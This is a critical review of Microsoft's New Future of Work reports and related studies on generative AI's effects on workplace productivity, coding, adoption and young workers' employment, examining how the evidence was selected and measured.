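# Jaime Teevan and Microsoft's New Future of Work reports since 2024: what they say about AI at work

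## The reports, their editors and how they choose evidence

Microsoft publishes the *New Future of Work* report, a yearly review of research on how work is changing. Since 2023 its main subject has been generative AI, meaning software that produces text, code, images or other content in response to a request. Most of these tools rest on large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text to produce language. The reports condense findings from many studies, by Microsoft's researchers and by outsiders, into short statements for a general academic audience.

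Jaime Teevan, chief scientist and technical fellow at Microsoft, is one of the editors and writes the introductions. Some of her earlier research was on "microproductivity", which means splitting a large task, such as writing a document, into pieces small enough to do in spare moments and giving each piece to the person or machine that can do it best.

The series grew out of a 2020 effort by researchers from across Microsoft to study remote work during the pandemic. According to Microsoft's *The New Future of Work* page, the first report, in 2021, covered remote work, and the second, in 2022, covered hybrid work, which is split between home and office. The 2023 report focused on LLMs, and the 2024 report on their use in real workplaces. *Microsoft New Future of Work Report 2025* (Butler, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) focuses on "collective productivity", its term for how well teams, organizations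 and communities get things done together. It is the latest edition as of December 5, 2026, though new ones usually come out in December.

### The 2023 baseline

*Microsoft New Future of Work Report 2023* (Butler, Jaffe and colleagues, 2023) took most of its evidence on productivity from laboratory experiments. In a typical experiment, researchers design a task, give some participants an AI tool and compare their speed and quality with those of participants who work without it. If the researchers assign the tool at random, the study is a randomized controlled trial, and they can attribute a difference in average results to the tool.

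Noy and Zhang found in an experiment that people using AI spent 37% less time on common writing tasks. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that Boston Consulting Group consultants with AI produced work of more than 40% higher quality on one simulated project. But when the model made mistakes, consultants who had it were 19 percentage points more likely to hand in a wrong solution. In programming, developers with GitHub Copilot built a small web server 56% faster than developers without it, but two other laboratory studies of AI coding help found no effect on speed or correctness.

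Copilot is Microsoft's name for its AI assistants, including GitHub Copilot for programming and Microsoft 365 Copilot for office software. The 2023 edition summarizes eight early studies, most of them on the office version, in which participants using Copilot finished set tasks in 26% to 73% of the time others took without it. Many of these studies found no meaningful effect on quality. In one, people who summarized a meeting with Copilot were much faster but caught an average of 11.1 of 15 required facts, against 12.4 for those without it. Business users saw more benefit to quality than the experiments showed, and 68% of those surveyed agreed that Copilot improved their work.

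These percentages do not apply to whole jobs, because most of the eight studies covered tasks on which LLMs seemed most likely to help. Butler and colleagues acknowledged this in 2023, writing that gains on the job would depend on whether other tasks benefit too and on how the tools fit into people's workflows. They did include one important study from a real workplace, in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed a company as it gave customer service workers an AI assistant in stages. Novices and low-skilled workers gained the most. The laboratory results showed the same pattern, with the less skilled half of the consultants improving by 43% and the more skilled half by 17%.

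The 2023 edition had much less evidence about teamwork. In its slide titles, AI "may" improve meetings and "may" help teams to plan, and much of the support comes from prototypes older than today's language models. A 2013 experiment, for example, gave teams live feedback on their conversation. Only teams that had been exchanging little information benefited, and showing two kinds of feedback at once made results worse. These findings are useful to designers of meeting software but reveal very little about how an LLM affects a team.

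Workers' experience looked good in the short run. Participants in a Copilot meeting study found the task 58% less draining than those without the tool, and 72% of surveyed business users said it reduced their mental effort on dull or repetitive work. The warnings came from other sources, largely older research on automation in aviation, driving and medicine. People struggle to monitor a machine for more than half an hour, and they are prone to overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong.

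To study adoption, Microsoft could count how often people in each US county searched for "ChatGPT" on Bing, its search engine. People searched for it more in counties with more college graduates. The edition notes that these searches measure interest in the tool rather than use.

### Teevan's introductions

In *Microsoft New Future of Work Report 2024*, Butler, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2024) set out to replace predictions and laboratory results with lessons from real use. In her introduction, Teevan describes work as purposeful, persistent and collaborative, and argues that AI changes how computers support all three qualities. People can state a purpose in ordinary language instead of translating it into commands. Knowledge that used to persist in documents now also takes shape in conversations, which AI systems can draw on later. She mostly describes support for collaboration as work in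 progress, with Microsoft building AI into shared spaces and learning how to prompt better conversations.

A year later, collaboration had become the main theme. Teevan wrote in the 2025 edition that the previous report had highlighted research showing "substantial gains in individual productivity", and that collective productivity was the next frontier. The 2024 slides are more cautious than her summary. They refer to "early signs" of real-world gains and to gains that AI is "likely" creating, and one includes a warning that the long-term effects may stay modest until firms restructure work. She also wrote that AI can help teams bridge gaps of time, distance and scale, "but only if built correctly". She is setting a goal for designers, so evidence that AI already makes teams more productive has to come from the studies themselves.

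In the 2025 introduction, Teevan also admits that she has announced a once-in-a-lifetime shift every year, and says that the reports now look to her like chapters of one story about digital collaboration. She said more about this in April 2026, when she, Butler and colleagues discussed the edition on *Ideas*, a Microsoft Research podcast. She had reread her old introductions and found that she had described work as changing forever in 2021, as changing faster than it had in a generation in 2022, and as having gone through two generational shifts by 2023. She still believes that a very big shift is under way, but no longer that a new one starts every year. Microsoft's publicity kept the older tone, with a blog post on the same edition, *New Future of Work*, calling this year's shift "especially sharp".

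### How an edition comes together

More than 50 people wrote the 2025 edition, a slide deck with eleven editors. On most slides, the title states a claim, the bullet points below it give findings with authors and dates, and the references are at the bottom, where the label "Microsoft Study" marks the company's own work. One slide from 2023 is titled "The evidence points to LLMs helping the least experienced the most". It cites four studies in support and a fifth, by Haslberger and colleagues, which includes cases where LLMs might widen the gap between workers, a possibility the title omits.

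Jenna Butler, a Microsoft researcher, has worked on the series from the start and is the first-named editor of all three editions on AI. She said on the podcast that the team takes on a subject only if it has a researcher in that area, can make "a pretty bold claim", and feels confident that the data support the claim on the slide.

Any reviewer would want the last condition, but the other two bias the selection. If coverage follows the expertise of Microsoft's staff, the reports can omit a question that nobody there works on, even if others have published a lot about it. A preference for bold claims puts mixed or null results at a disadvantage, although some do appear. Butler did not describe any search terms or inclusion rules fixed in advance, which systematic reviews use to let outsiders check what was left out.

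In her introduction to the 2023 edition, Teevan similarly described it as a complement to the literature, not a synthesis of all of it. It concentrated on areas that the editors thought deserved more attention, or where Microsoft's research offered a particular view. It includes slides on two topics from Teevan's own research, microproductivity and "slow search", her earlier work on what a search engine could do with minutes instead of milliseconds. This selection doesn't make the cited results wrong, but it does make the number of studies on a slide a poor guide to the balance of evidence in the field, and we can infer almost nothing from a study's absence from an edition.

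### A standard for measurement

The 2024 edition includes a test that readers can also apply to the reports themselves. In one slide, the report draws on work by Microsoft researchers and argues that evaluations of generative AI should borrow from the social sciences, which have long had to measure contested concepts, and should distinguish a concept from the instrument that measures it. It proposes that many measurement tasks fit one template: "measure the [amount] of a [concept] in [instances] from a [population]".

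Take "time saved by Copilot users". The concept seems simple, but a saving is the difference between two durations:

time saved = time the work would have taken without Copilot − time it took with Copilot

When a worker uses an AI tool, nobody observes how long the work would have taken without it. Researchers have to estimate that time from a comparison group or ask the worker to guess. They also have to decide whether the time with the tool includes checking and correcting the output, and whether a colleague's time counts if the colleague does the correcting. The time saved could be reported as a mean, a median or a percentage, and measured per task, per email or per working day. It could cover everyone with a licence or only the people who use the tool often.

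The three figures below are from the 2023 and 2024 editions, sorted by the template. The survey was about generative AI in general, not only Copilot.

| Source of the figure | Amount | Concept | Instances | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory studies (2023 edition) | 26–73% of the time others needed | Time to finish a set task | Single tasks, such as summarizing a meeting | Participants in the experiments |
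| Survey of 31,000 people (2024 edition) | At least 30 minutes a day | Time that users say they save | Working days | The 29% who use generative AI several times a week |
| Workplace trial (2024 edition) | 4% less time | Time spent on email | Email during the trial | Employees in more than 60 organizations |

The three figures measure different things, though a headline could call any of them "time saved". Who is included in the average alone makes a large difference. If the 29% in the survey save 30 minutes a day and everyone else saves nothing, the average over all 31,000 is 8.7 minutes. The email figure comes from an early report on a field experiment, a randomized trial on people doing their ordinary jobs. Spending less time on email saves time only if the work did not move somewhere else.

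Butler and colleagues noted in the same 2024 edition that in many studies people perceive larger time savings than they actually make. They suggested that the tools might reduce effort or make tasks more enjoyable, which timing a task wouldn't capture. Another possible explanation is that people are bad at estimating how long a task would otherwise have taken. The template also helps here, because effort, enjoyment and time are separate concepts, and a study would have to measure each of them to tell the two explanations apart.

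### Microsoft's interest in the results

Microsoft sells the tools that these reports assess. The initiative behind the reports says that it exists both to study work with AI and to "help Microsoft build" a new future of work. Outsiders cannot always check the evidence. On a slide about how organizations adopt AI, Butler and colleagues cite a 2025 Microsoft study, *The Future of Enterprise*, whose reference reads "Internal". They use it, alongside published work in each case, to support the claims that workers can resist AI products imposed from above and that products which amplify human expertise can promote adoption.

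Other references in the 2025 edition are marked "in prep." or "under review". One is an analysis of telemetry, the records that software keeps of what its users do, from 50,000 users of Microsoft Word. Even if it is published, an independent team would need Microsoft's cooperation to repeat the work, because the raw records come from the company's own product.

The editors reply that the edition represents the contributing researchers' perspectives "rather than Microsoft's corporate views". The contents are better evidence of this than the disclaimer, because they include findings that a sales brochure would leave out. The 2025 edition has a slide on "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but is wrong, incomplete or empty, so that the recipient has to repair it. In the survey it cites, 40% of 1,150 US employees had received some in the past month. According to another slide, people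 who use AI often strike others as lazier and less competent.

Microsoft's commercial interest is easier to see in the remedies. For workslop, the edition proposes better ways to measure quality and training that helps employees catch bad output. For teams, Teevan proposes better design. These ideas are sensible, and all rest on the assumption that organizations will keep using the tools. Microsoft gives less attention to whether some work would go better without AI, as one might expect of a company that is building it.

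### How quickly an edition dates

Early in the 2025 edition, a slide on AI capabilities cites work by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The slide gives a doubling time of about 7 months. It also calls this the "reliable" task length, which overstates a 50% success rate. Less than a year later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put METR's doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the older rate.

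METR's tasks are largely software tasks, so its figures give no reason to expect office productivity to grow at that pace. They are more useful for judging how dated the reports' evidence is. A field experiment takes months to run and more months to write up. If a trial ended a year before the edition citing it appeared, then at the newer rate the best models at publication could handle software tasks about ten times as long as the models available to the trial's participants could.

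## Field experiments on individual productivity

### The Microsoft 365 Copilot trial

The main new evidence in the 2024 edition came from a field experiment on Microsoft 365 Copilot with more than 6,000 employees in over 60 organizations. Butler and colleagues reported preliminary results showing that workers produced 10% more documents and read 11% fewer emails. Microsoft researchers have since described the trial more fully in two papers, which did not confirm all of the early results.

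The trial made use of a cap of 300 licences per firm while Copilot was new. Microsoft's marketing team recruited large firms that agreed to allocate at least 50 of their licences by lottery. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports that 7,137 workers at 66 firms took part between September 2023 and October 2024, and that half of them got access. Firms agreed to maintain this split for six months. Nobody told the workers with access which tasks to use Copilot for, and workers in both groups may also have used other tools, such as ChatGPT.

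The researchers had telemetry from before and after the lottery, so they could compare changes:

effect = change in the Copilot group − change in the comparison group

This removes lasting differences between workers, such as a manager always receiving more email than a programmer, and anything that affects a whole firm at once, such as a busy season.

Many workers with a licence rarely used it, and the median one used Copilot in 39% of the weeks. Dillon and colleagues therefore give two estimates for each outcome. The first is the average effect of getting a licence, used or not. The second is the effect on people who became regular users because they got a licence, with regular use defined as using Copilot in at least half of the weeks. The second estimate is roughly the first divided by the share of workers who became regular users because of the licence lottery. For email, the two estimates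 are 1.29 and 3.56 hours saved a week, which implies a share of about 36%. The second estimate attributes any time saved by occasional users to regular users, so it can overstate the effect of regular use.

The table shows how the results changed from the 2024 edition to *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, January 2025) and then to the May 2025 version of *Shifting Work Patterns*. The figures from the two papers measure the effect of getting a licence. It is unclear from the text of the 2024 slide whether its figures cover everyone with a licence or only those who used it.

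| | 2024 edition | January 2025 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | Over 6,000 workers, more than 60 organizations | Over 6,000 workers, 56 firms | 7,137 workers, 66 firms |
| Email | 11% fewer read, 4% less time | 6% fewer read, 7% less reading time | 11% less time in email sessions |
| Number of documents | 10% more produced | 5% more Word documents created | 4% more completed, not statistically significant |
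| Time to complete a document | No figure | 6% shorter | 3% shorter, not statistically significant |
| Time in meetings | No figure | No significant change | No significant change |

Both analyses found that Copilot saved time on email, but the size of the saving depends heavily on how email time is defined. In January the researchers counted only time spent reading, which came to 2.8 hours a week without Copilot, and a licence saved 12 minutes of that. In May they counted whole email sessions, including replies, which came to 11.7 hours a week, and a licence saved 77 minutes. The May saving was more than six times as large in minutes, but as a share of the time counted it rose only from 7% to 11%.

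The wider measure can overstate the time spent on email, because a session continues until the worker has gone 15 minutes without opening another email. Someone who opens two emails ten minutes apart counts as emailing for the whole ten minutes. Copilot users also grouped their email into fewer sessions, so some of the measured saving may come from handling email in batches, which could help concentration, rather than from spending less time on each message. The estimates also changed between drafts. In an April 2025 abstract, Dillon and colleagues put the saving at 3 hours a week for people who used the tool, and in May they put it at 3.6 hours for those who used it in more than half of the weeks.

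The increase in completed documents shrank, and by May it was no longer statistically significant. The data were compatible with anything from about 2% fewer documents to 10% more. The researchers had made the statistical test stricter by accounting for similar results among workers at the same firm and for the number of outcomes they were testing. They had also limited the analysis to 2,525 workers who used Word regularly before the trial. Workers with a licence still completed documents 14% sooner when at least one colleague also contributed. The January paper had found that they replied to email 18 minutes faster on average, but this result did not reappear in May, when the researchers timed replies from the moment an email arrived.

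These measures track activity rather than output. Microsoft's telemetry records that someone opened an email or edited a file, but the researchers never saw the contents. Ten per cent more documents could mean more finished work, the same work in shorter files, or drafts that nobody needed. Reading fewer emails could mean better sorting or missed information, although workers with Copilot replied to about as many conversations as before. "Concentration time", which rose by about four hours a week for regular users, counts any block of at least 30 minutes in the working day without activity in Outlook, Microsoft's email program. Dillon and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up clear measures of productivity to study a broad set of workers. The caption in the 2024 edition described the preliminary results less carefully, as a "significant and moderate improvement to productivity".

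Use also varied widely between firms. Workers with a licence used Copilot in 6% of weeks at the firm with the lowest use and in 75% at the firm with the highest. A worker's firm explained about 26% of the variation in use, while their earlier habits in email, meetings and documents explained only 12%. The researchers suspect that training and management practices account for the differences between firms, but they couldn't observe either. All the firms were large and wanted to try Copilot early, so the results are a poor guide to small or reluctant firms.

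### Trials with programmers

Programmers' productivity is easier to study because they leave records of finished work. Researchers often count pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes into a project's code. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 electronics manufacturer. Each company gave a random subset of its developers GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code completions as they typed. Across 4,867 developers, the tool raised the number of completed tasks, measured by pull requests, by 26%.

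The 26% figure is for developers who used Copilot, and the average over everyone who had access would be lower. The estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error, which measures how far chance would typically move it, is 10.3 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%. The 2024 edition leaves out the standard error. The tool very probably helped, but a company deciding what to pay for it would want a narrower range. The published version of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* also reports that results varied between the three companies.

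Demirer told MIT Sloan that the companies designed and ran the experiments and the researchers analyzed the data. The trials ran from January 2022 to May 2024, according to their registry entry, also titled *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work* (Peng, 2024). Peng, a co-author who works at Microsoft, first registered them in October 2024, after they had ended. Researchers register trials in advance so that they can't choose the most favorable outcome afterwards. Late registration isn't evidence that anyone did so here, but it gives readers less protection.

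*Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2024), a smaller trial inside one large software company, found no statistically significant effect of GitHub Copilot on code changes, pull requests or time spent programming. The researchers invited 10,000 engineers, and 228 eligible volunteers enrolled. Those new to Copilot were randomly assigned to get it or go without it for three weeks. The researchers compared telemetry from those weeks with the six weeks before.

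The trial is weak evidence that Copilot had no effect. After the researchers excluded people who dropped out or broke the rules, 35 engineers remained in the group with Copilot and 29 in the group without. A quarter of the comparison group admitted trying generative AI, and a quarter of the Copilot group never used it. Many engineers had little time to code in those weeks because of planning, on-call duty or holidays. The researchers calculated a statistical power of 6% for code changes, which means the trial had a 6% chance of detecting an effect of the size they estimated.

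Attitudes changed much more than the telemetry measures did. Among engineers who got Copilot, average agreement with "I like using AI coding tools" rose from 2.72 to 3.61. They also came to see such tools as more useful, but not more trustworthy. One participant wrote in a diary that suggestions from Copilot's chat had raised productivity by 50%, while others complained that checking the code took up the time they had saved. According to the paper, 84% reported positive changes in how they worked. The 2024 edition, citing a forthcoming version, puts the share reporting a change at 88%, with more "fun work" and less "boilerplate work".

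### Slower, while feeling faster

METR, the group behind the time-horizon measurements, ran a trial that could test people's impressions directly. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. For each of 246 tasks, they randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. Each developer worked both with and without it, which allows a fair comparison even in a small group. When they could use AI, most developers chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

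Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%, but it had increased their time by 19%.

The 2024 edition noted that people tend to overestimate how much time AI saves them. The developers studied by Becker and colleagues made a worse error, believing AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Inexperience probably doesn't explain this, since they knew the projects well and had just done the work themselves. The result is a reason to be cautious about any survey that asks users how much time AI saves them.

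The slowdown may not generalize to other settings. As ITPro's *Think AI coding tools are speeding up work?* reported, METR described it as a snapshot of AI in one setting. Experts on a mature project have less to gain from a suggestion than newcomers do, and they can spot more of its faults, which then take time to fix. In a trial inside a company, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), developers with AI were about 21% faster after adjustment for other factors. The trials also measured different things. Cui and colleagues counted pull requests, which can increase if developers split the same work into smaller pieces, whereas METR timed whole tasks.

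The tools have also changed. At METR's newer doubling rate, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would have grown about 32-fold in the 18 months since June 2025, so the 19% figure is not a reliable estimate for current models. The developers' misjudgment is more likely to last, because better models don't obviously improve people's sense of time.

### Who gains

Brynjolfsson and colleagues, whose study was already in the 2023 edition, found that customer service workers with an AI assistant resolved 14% more issues per hour. Novices and low-skilled workers improved by 34%, while experienced workers hardly improved. In a call center, good suggestions can make up for experience that new employees lack. Issues resolved per hour is a much more direct measure of output than emails read. But the company introduced the tool in stages. Unless the order is random, a staged rollout gives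 weaker evidence than a randomized trial, because the workers who get the tool first may differ from those who get it later.

Cui and colleagues found a similar pattern among programmers. Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt the tool and gained more from it. The 2023 laboratory studies had similar results. Together, these findings might suggest that AI helps the weakest workers most.

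An experiment by Otis and colleagues, who gave small-business owners in Kenya access to an AI assistant, contradicts this. According to the 2024 edition, the profits of strong performers rose by just over 15%, while weak performers did about 8% worse, and the average effect was not statistically significant. A caption on the same slide says instead that lower-performing businesses "see bigger impacts". The text is right, since Dillon and colleagues' January paper summarizes the same research as an improvement of 0.19 standard deviations on an index of business performance, and only for entrepreneurs who started above the median. The caption is probably a copying mistake, because it closely resembles the one for customer service above it.

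One possible reason for the difference is the kind of help AI gave. A customer service worker gets a suggested answer to a question other customers have asked before, while an entrepreneur gets advice and has to decide which of it suits the business and how to carry it out. If this is right, AI narrows the gap between workers when it supplies the skill they lack, and widens it when they need that skill to use its help. Two studies can't establish this, because their participants, tools and measures also differed, but they do show that novices don't always gain the most.

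### The materials study that MIT disowned

The 2024 edition gave another example of the best performers gaining most. It reported that scientists using AI at the research laboratory of a large US firm discovered 44% more materials, which led to a 17% rise in product innovation. The top scientists nearly doubled their output, while the bottom third benefited little. The source was a preprint by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an economics doctoral student at MIT.

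On May 16, 2025, MIT disowned the paper, stating in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. MIT reached this conclusion after a confidential internal review and asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the preprint server arXiv. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, who are thanked in a footnote to the paper, had reported concerns to the university. They said that nobody should rely on the findings in academic or public discussion. MIT cited student privacy in withholding the details of the review, but said the author was no longer at the university.

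The 44% should therefore be discarded, not treated as a high estimate. The preprint had appeared only in November 2024 and no journal had published it, but the 2024 edition presented it beside established studies without any caution. Dillon and colleagues, too, still listed it among early studies of real workplaces on May 6, ten days before MIT's announcement. Copies of the 2024 edition saved before then carry the claim without a warning, and anyone quoting the slide on skill differences should leave that claim out.

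### What random assignment leaves open

In surveys, people who choose to use AI may be more ambitious than those who don't, or have jobs that suit it better. Assigning access by lottery removes this problem, so the email result deserves more trust than most figures in the reports. But it is the effect of one version of a tool on the people in the trial, compared with whatever they would otherwise have used.

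The trials were also short, lasting three weeks for *Dear Diary* and six months for Microsoft 365 Copilot. The email saving appeared in the first month and lasted through the study, so novelty is an unlikely explanation. However, weekly use peaked at 55% of workers when they first got access and settled at about 37% in the last two months. Over a longer period, workers might learn better uses for the tool or lose skills they no longer practise, and firms might reorganize jobs around it. Dillon and colleagues expect the patterns they found to be "only the beginning of a new era of work", but six months of data cannot test that forecast.

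Quality is missing from the data because Microsoft's researchers chose not to look at the contents of anyone's work, to protect the privacy of workers and firms. A trial could measure quality by having independent judges grade a sample of documents without knowing who had used AI, or by counting how often colleagues had to correct the documents. Counting pull requests doesn't measure quality either, because code can be accepted into a project and still cause trouble months later.

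The comparison can be distorted if Copilot use affects colleagues who don't have the tool. Suppose Copilot makes emails so easy to write that its users send longer ones. Colleagues in the comparison group would then spend more time reading, and the Copilot group would look better by contrast even if nobody had saved any time. Conversely, clearer documents from Copilot users could save their colleagues time, making the tool look less useful than it is.

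In the Copilot trial, the median worker had just one close coworker with access. Dillon and colleagues found no significant difference in the effects for people with more such coworkers. But even in that group, only 37% of close coworkers had Copilot on average, so they could easily have missed an effect that appears when a whole team has it. Assigning whole teams by lottery and measuring every member's work would be a better test.

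## Surveys, usage logs and employment records

For evidence on how many people use AI at work and what has happened to jobs across a whole economy, the editions after 2023 rely on surveys, logs of chatbot conversations and employment records. Trials can't measure either, since they only show what a tool did for the people who took part. The other sources cover far more people than any trial, but those people weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so it is much harder to tell what AI caused.

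### How many people use AI at work

In 2023 Microsoft could count only searches for ChatGPT. A year later, Butler and colleagues cited two large surveys of use, one American and one Danish, and added a German one in the 2025 edition. Each survey asked different people about a different thing, so the figures don't establish a trend, even though they look like one when read in order.

| Figure | Who answered | What counted as use |
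|---|---|---|
| 28.1% (2024 edition) | 5,000 people reflecting the US population | Generative AI for work |
| Half (2024 edition) | 100,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations | ChatGPT |
| 38% (2025 edition) | Employed people in Germany | AI for work |

The Danish average depends on which occupations the researchers picked, because use ranged from 34% among financial advisors to 79% among software developers. The German survey seems to have used a wider definition of AI. Its chart in the 2025 edition covers "AI-based systems" that "recognize and process", which could include speech recognition and other non-generative software.

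Even within one country, surveys that define AI use differently can make it appear to grow. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, a study of US payrolls, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) cite one survey in which 23% of Americans used generative AI for work every week in late 2024, and another in which 46% had adopted LLMs at work by mid-2025. Use probably grew, but it did not necessarily double, since the first survey counted only weekly users. In August 2026 the same economists put adoption among US workers at close to 50%, still citing work from 2024 and 2025. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) has newer data, but all 20,000 workers in its survey already used AI, so it can't show what share of workers do.

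The 2025 edition reports that messages from business users of ChatGPT increased eightfold in a year, but this could mean more business customers, more users at each customer, or more messages from the same people.

The 2025 edition also includes two findings on gender, which can both be true because one is about work and the other about consumer use. In a 2024 US survey, 29.1% of men and 23.5% of women used generative AI for work. Among consumer users of ChatGPT, more than 80% were male in early 2023, but the gap had closed by 2025, according to an analysis that inferred gender from first names. Microsoft's April 2026 blog post mentioned only the gap at work, in the present tense.

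### From conversations to occupations

Logs show what people use AI for. In a Microsoft study of Bing Copilot, the company's search chatbot, Tomlinson and colleagues classified each conversation by both the work activity the user wanted to accomplish and the activity the AI performed. If someone asks how to fix a printer, for example, the user's activity is repairing equipment and the AI's is explaining. The researchers then matched these activities to the occupations that involve them, and found that AI was most applicable to sales, computing, media and administrative jobs.

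Anthropic's researchers sorted several million conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, into tasks from O*NET, a US database of what each occupation involves. They linked 37% of Claude's use to computer and mathematical occupations. They classified the task rather than the user's job, so a student's programming homework counts towards software development. The mix of tasks also depends on the product. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing make up about 80% of messages to ChatGPT.

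One slide on logs in the 2025 edition appears to contain a mistake. Its title says that AI use in low-income countries is growing "particularly for schooling", but the text below says that chatbot use for school rises with a country's income, while leisure use falls. Butler and colleagues suggest that the share of school-age people and the amount of leisure time may explain the pattern. That explanation fits the title, because poorer countries tend to have more children and richer ones more leisure, so the text probably has the two trends reversed.

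None of these studies can predict which jobs will disappear. If AI halves the time needed for tasks that fill 40% of a worker's day, the same output takes 80% of the hours, so each worker can produce 25% more. Employment then stays the same if customers want 25% more at the new price. If they want 40% more, the employer needs 12% more workers, and if they want no more than before, it needs 20% fewer. Butler and colleagues make the same point with bank tellers, whose employment rose after cash machines arrived because their jobs shifted to other tasks. Wages are also hard to predict, but in theory they are most likely to rise when AI takes over the parts of a job that need the least expertise.

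### Time savings without a trial

According to the 2025 edition, employees using ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT sold to organizations, estimated that AI saved them 40 to 60 minutes a day, or 8% to 12.5% of an eight-hour day. The estimates come from a survey for a report by OpenAI, which sells the product. Such a survey would miss people who tried AI and gave it up. METR's programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, which is a good reason not to treat these estimates as measurements. Microsoft's blog post repeats the range but attributes it to "surveyed enterprise users of AI", without mentioning OpenAI.

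Anthropic used a language model to estimate time savings from Claude conversations. The estimates ranged from 20% for checking diagnostic images to 80–85% for legal and management tasks. They rely on the model's guesses rather than users' guesses.

The Microsoft study of 50,000 Word users used telemetry instead. Verma and Counts had an LLM group a month of logged actions into activities, such as editing content or applying styles, and then compared the time spent with and without Copilot. They found an average difference of 7 minutes for each Copilot output that a user accepted. A separate breakdown by activity showed differences of 10.7 minutes for editing content and 0.6 minutes for applying themes and styles. The figures don't show the direction of these differences, but the slide's title describes them as savings.

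Everyone in the study had Copilot and chose when to use it. If people use Copilot for routine documents and write difficult ones themselves, the Copilot documents will take less time even if the tool doesn't help. Counting per accepted output also makes Copilot look better, because it leaves out cases where a user spends several minutes on suggestions and then rejects them all. Butler and colleagues are careful to write "associated with" here. The Microsoft 365 Copilot trial, which assigned licences by lottery, is much better evidence that the tool saves time.

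### Workslop

AI can save one person time but make more work for a colleague. The best-known evidence in the 2025 edition is a survey that Niederhoffer and colleagues published in *Harvard Business Review* about workslop, which is AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks substance. In the survey, 40% of employees had recently received workslop. Of this material, 40% passed between peers, 18% went up to managers and 16% went down from them. Respondents estimated that workslop made up 15% of content. It is unclear from the 2025 edition whether that average covers everyone or only those who had received some. If it covers only recipients and the rest received none, the average for all employees would be 6%.

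The survey shows that many employees believe they are receiving bad AI work. It is weaker evidence of how much such work exists, since recipients could be wrong about whether the work was poor or whether AI had produced it. In one experiment in the 2025 edition, reviewers rated software engineers as less competent for identical code if the engineers had used AI, so some respondents may have judged work more harshly because they suspected AI. Colleagues also sent each other careless reports before 2022, and a single survey with no baseline can't show how much of the problem is new.

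Butler and colleagues suggest that workslop "may be a key reason" why individual gains don't appear at the organizational level. This is plausible, but to test it, a researcher would need to measure how much time the sender saved and how much time the recipient spent fixing the same piece of work.

### Jobs and earnings

The 2025 edition cites large Danish and US studies that found no significant effect of AI on unemployment, working hours or job openings. Results on earnings range from slight increases to no effect to lower salaries in high-wage occupations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly cites one Danish and one US study that found no discernible effect on overall employment.

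Freelancers felt an effect sooner. In the 2024 edition, Butler and colleagues cite a study of the online marketplace Upwork, which found that freelancers in affected work such as writing had 2% fewer jobs and 5.2% lower earnings than those in unaffected work. Other research in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that demand fell for freelance writing and translation but rose 24% for machine learning programming. Clients can stop hiring freelancers at short notice, so these figures are weak evidence about salaried employees.

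Young employees are the main exception to the stable totals. The 2025 edition reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs highly exposed to AI fell by about 13% compared with less exposed jobs. Microsoft's blog post, published four months later, gives 16%. Both figures come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University, who use records from ADP, the largest US payroll company.

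A large fall in employment among young workers can easily go unnoticed in a national total. In the latest ADP data, workers aged 22 to 25 are less than 10% of the sample, and 57% of them were in the occupations more exposed to AI in November 2022. An 11% fall in employment among young workers in those occupations removes at most about 0.6% of all jobs.

### Where the 13% and 16% come from

The economists ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how far an LLM could do or speed up their tasks, and divided them into five groups. The ranking is a judgment about tasks and doesn't show whether a given employer uses AI. They then compared young workers in the most and least exposed groups within the same firm. This comparison would remove the effect of a firm cutting hiring for everyone because sales fell, but not the effect of a shock that hit only the exposed occupations.

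The abstract of the first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, from August 2025, gives the result as 13%, using data through July. The November version gives 16%, using data through September. The 2025 New Future of Work report came out in December but cited the August figure.

Both percentages look slightly too high. The regressions measure change in log points, or hundredths of a natural logarithm, which are close to percentages when changes are small. The estimates were falls of 11.7 log points in August and 15 in November:

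1 − e^(−0.117) ≈ 11%
1 − e^(−0.15) ≈ 14%

Treating the same numbers as increases gives about 12% and 16%, much closer to the published figures, so the authors may have converted the numbers in the wrong direction.

In August 2026 they released a new version, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), with data to June and a simpler headline figure of 19%. It no longer compares workers within firms. Since November 2022, employment at ages 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three:

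shortfall = 1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 19%

The 19% figure measures something different from the earlier 13% and 16%, so the three do not form a single trend. On the new measure, the shortfall grew by 4 percentage points, from 15% in July 2025 to 19%.

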